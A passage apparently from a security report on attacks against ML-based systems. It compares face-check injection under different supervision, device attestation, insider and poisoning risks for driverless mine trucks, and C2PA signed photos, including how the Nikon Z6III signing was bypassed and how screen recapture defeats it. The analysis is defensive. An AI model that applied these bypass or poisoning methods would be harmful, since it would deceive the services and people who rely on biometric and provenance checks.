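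The scoring rules make it possible to change only the supervision. Suppose that a moderately skilled attacker needs two days to prepare a virtual camera and a face swap, and less than an hour to repeat the attack. He uses ordinary equipment and a photo from social media. Under the draft's rules, this illustrative attack scores as follows:

| Supervision | Score | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody watching | 6 | Too low for a rating |
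| An operator watching remotely and briefly | 11 | Basic |
| A guard beside the user, checking thoroughly | No score | Not practical |

The experts drafting the standard based these scores on their judgment, not on measured success rates. Still, the scores support the view that an on-site guard protects against injection much better than an operator on a video call.

Device attestation lets a service check the phone itself. A chip in the phone holds a secret key that the owner can't normally read. The service sends a random number, and the phone returns it in a message that is signed with the key and identifies the operating system and the app. If either has been altered, the service can refuse the face check. An emulator would fail because it has no genuine key, and the modified phones in the Shanghai case would probably have failed too.

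Attestation covers the phone's software but not the scene in front of it, so an attacker can still hold a screen up to an unmodified phone. This replaces the injection attack with a presentation attack, which the best detectors now handle well. With more skill, the attacker could also connect a false signal to the phone's camera socket, though a key inside the camera would make that harder. Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* reports that experts consider such keys possible but unlikely to become mandatory soon. Neither CEN/TS 18099 nor the ISO/IEC draft evaluates the cryptography that attestation relies on.

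The same experts warn that border systems could become more exposed to injection as they rely more on digital transmission. Registration at home is the clearest example. If an impostor injects a picture that links his own face to somebody else's passport, his real face can later match that picture at a well-supervised gate.

### Driverless trucks behind a fence

When driving moves from public roads to a fenced site, the operator gains control of the surroundings. The mining company Rio Tinto began testing driverless trucks at its iron ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia in 2008. Staff in Perth, about 1,500 kilometres away, now supervise large fleets there. The company decides who may enter, where the roads go and what stands beside them.

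A stranger therefore can't easily put stickers on a sign, lay a false patch on the road or set up a projector. The laser attack on lidar worked at up to 110 metres, but in a large mine the haul roads may be kilometres from the fence. A container port offers less protection because it is smaller and because outside lorry drivers, any of whom could bring in a printed pattern, enter it every day.

The fence around a mine is only part of the reason roadside attacks stop working there. Mining trucks mostly follow stored routes using precise satellite positioning, and they detect obstacles with radar and lasers. They don't have to read stop signs, so a sticker on one would have no effect even if an attacker got past the fence. Because the company controls the site, it can replace the vulnerable vision model with a map, so this case changes the technology as well as the setting.

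The remaining attacks require an insider or access by radio. A dispatcher or an intruder in the control system could change a route or mark a closed road as open. A mechanic could tamper with a sensor or install altered software while a truck is in the workshop. These attacks require no adversarial pattern, and one change to the shared map could affect every truck that uses it.

Mistakes at mines that use driverless trucks can be dangerous even without an attacker. Western Australia's mining regulator reported a collision in 2014 between a driverless truck and a water cart driven by a person. An insider who changed a truck's route without telling nearby drivers could cause a similar crash.

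An attacker might also jam the satellite signals or the wireless network that the trucks depend on from outside the fence. A well-designed truck stops when it loses either one, so the most likely result is lost production. The closed site may be more vulnerable to jamming than the public road, because a car that steers mainly by its cameras can continue for a while without satellite positioning.

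Poisoning could also become easier for an insider if the company trains a vision model on recordings from the site. At a site with only ten junctions, placing false cues at one junction, as in the simulated billboard attack, would affect a tenth of the training scenes.

A depot for driverless taxis has a different weakness, because cleaners, mechanics and charging staff can get close to many cars every night and have time to open a panel. The researchers who attacked Tesla's computers bought theirs, but a depot worker would have access to computers that go back on public roads in the morning. The fence keeps out an attacker with a sticker, but the company still has to decide how much to trust its depot workers.

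### Photos signed by the camera

In image forensics, signed capture reduces the attacker's contact with the input by protecting the picture from the moment the camera records it. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. In outline, it works like this:

1. The camera computes a hash of the picture, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
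2. It combines the hash with details such as the time and the camera model.
3. It signs this record with a secret key and attaches a certificate, which contains the matching public key.
4. A viewer's software computes the hash again, checks the signature with the public key, and checks that a trusted authority issued the certificate.

C2PA maintains a list of approved authorities. Editing software can add its own signed record of the changes it makes, so a newspaper can crop a photo without losing the photo's history.

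Checking an image against a signature of its hash defeats the attacks that work best on forensic detectors. Changing even one pixel by a single brightness step changes the hash, so the signature no longer matches. A better surrogate model doesn't help the attacker, because the check involves no trained model.

A valid signature proves that the holder of a certain key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since, but it doesn't prove that the scene was real or that the caption is true.

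#### How a Nikon signed a flying pug

Nikon added C2PA signing to its Z6III camera in August 2025, with an update that lets users load a certificate through Nikon's cloud service. Within weeks, the photographer Adam Horshack had found a way to bypass it. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* describes how he copied a raw file from a camera without C2PA onto the Z6III's memory card and used the multiple-exposure function to combine it with a black picture. The black picture added nothing visible, so the result looked like the copied photo, and the camera signed it as if it had taken the photo itself.

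Nikon suspended the service on 5 September, as PetaPixel's *Nikon Suspends C2PA Functionality on the Z6 III Due to Authentication Issue* (2025) reported. Horshack then converted an AI-generated image of a pug flying a plane into Nikon's raw format and got the camera to sign that too, according to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025). An ordinary camera function accepted a file from outside, so he didn't have to break the cryptography or steal a key.

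Nikon later confirmed that it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*. But heise online's *Photo news* reports that other checking sites still accepted the false images. Part of the difficulty is that a photo should remain valid after its certificate expires, or every old picture would eventually fail the check. C2PA therefore uses trusted timestamps, which show whether a photo was signed before or after a problem. Timestamps don't help much in Nikon's case. Honest photographers and a forger could have signed pictures in the same week, so revoking all the certificates also casts doubt on the honest photos.

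#### Keys, staged scenes and screens

A forger who can't change a signed file has to attack an earlier step, for example by stealing the signing key. In 2011 the Russian company ElcomSoft extracted the key from an older Nikon authentication system, and anyone who had it could have signed a fake. Separate keys for each camera limit the damage, since the manufacturer can revoke one without affecting the others. But an attacker can own the camera, and so has as much time to work on it as on a car's computer.

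An attacker can also stage a scene, such as an accident, and photograph it, or give a real photo a false caption. This requires no technical skill, and neither the signature nor a pixel-based detector would reveal the deception.

The forger can also display a generated picture on a good screen and photograph it with a signing camera. The signature is valid because the camera did take the picture. Photographing a screen already weakened most detectors in the recapture tests, and signing cameras make this simple physical attack more valuable by giving the fake a valid signature too. A newsroom still has reason to examine a signed photo for moiré, odd reflections or shadows that don't fit. Cameras that also measure depth could help.

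#### What does a missing signature mean?

Forgers can avoid all this work if viewers accept unsigned pictures. Google brought signing to ordinary phone buyers in August 2025 with the Pixel 10, which signs every photo taken with its built-in camera app. But most cameras still in use don't sign anything, and many websites remove the signed record when they process an upload.

Suppose that one photo in ten on a platform is fake and that no fake has a signature. If 5% of the genuine photos have one, the probability that an unsigned photo is fake is

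0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.95) ≈ 10.5%

which is hardly more than before. If 90% of the genuine photos had signatures, the probability would be about 53%. Even then, nearly half of the unsigned photos would be real, and some would come from people with old phones or good reasons to hide who took the picture.

Signed capture is most useful where the recipient can insist on it. A news agency can give its photographers signing cameras and refuse unsigned files from them. It can't require this of a witness who filmed an explosion, so it still needs forensic tools and people to judge that footage.
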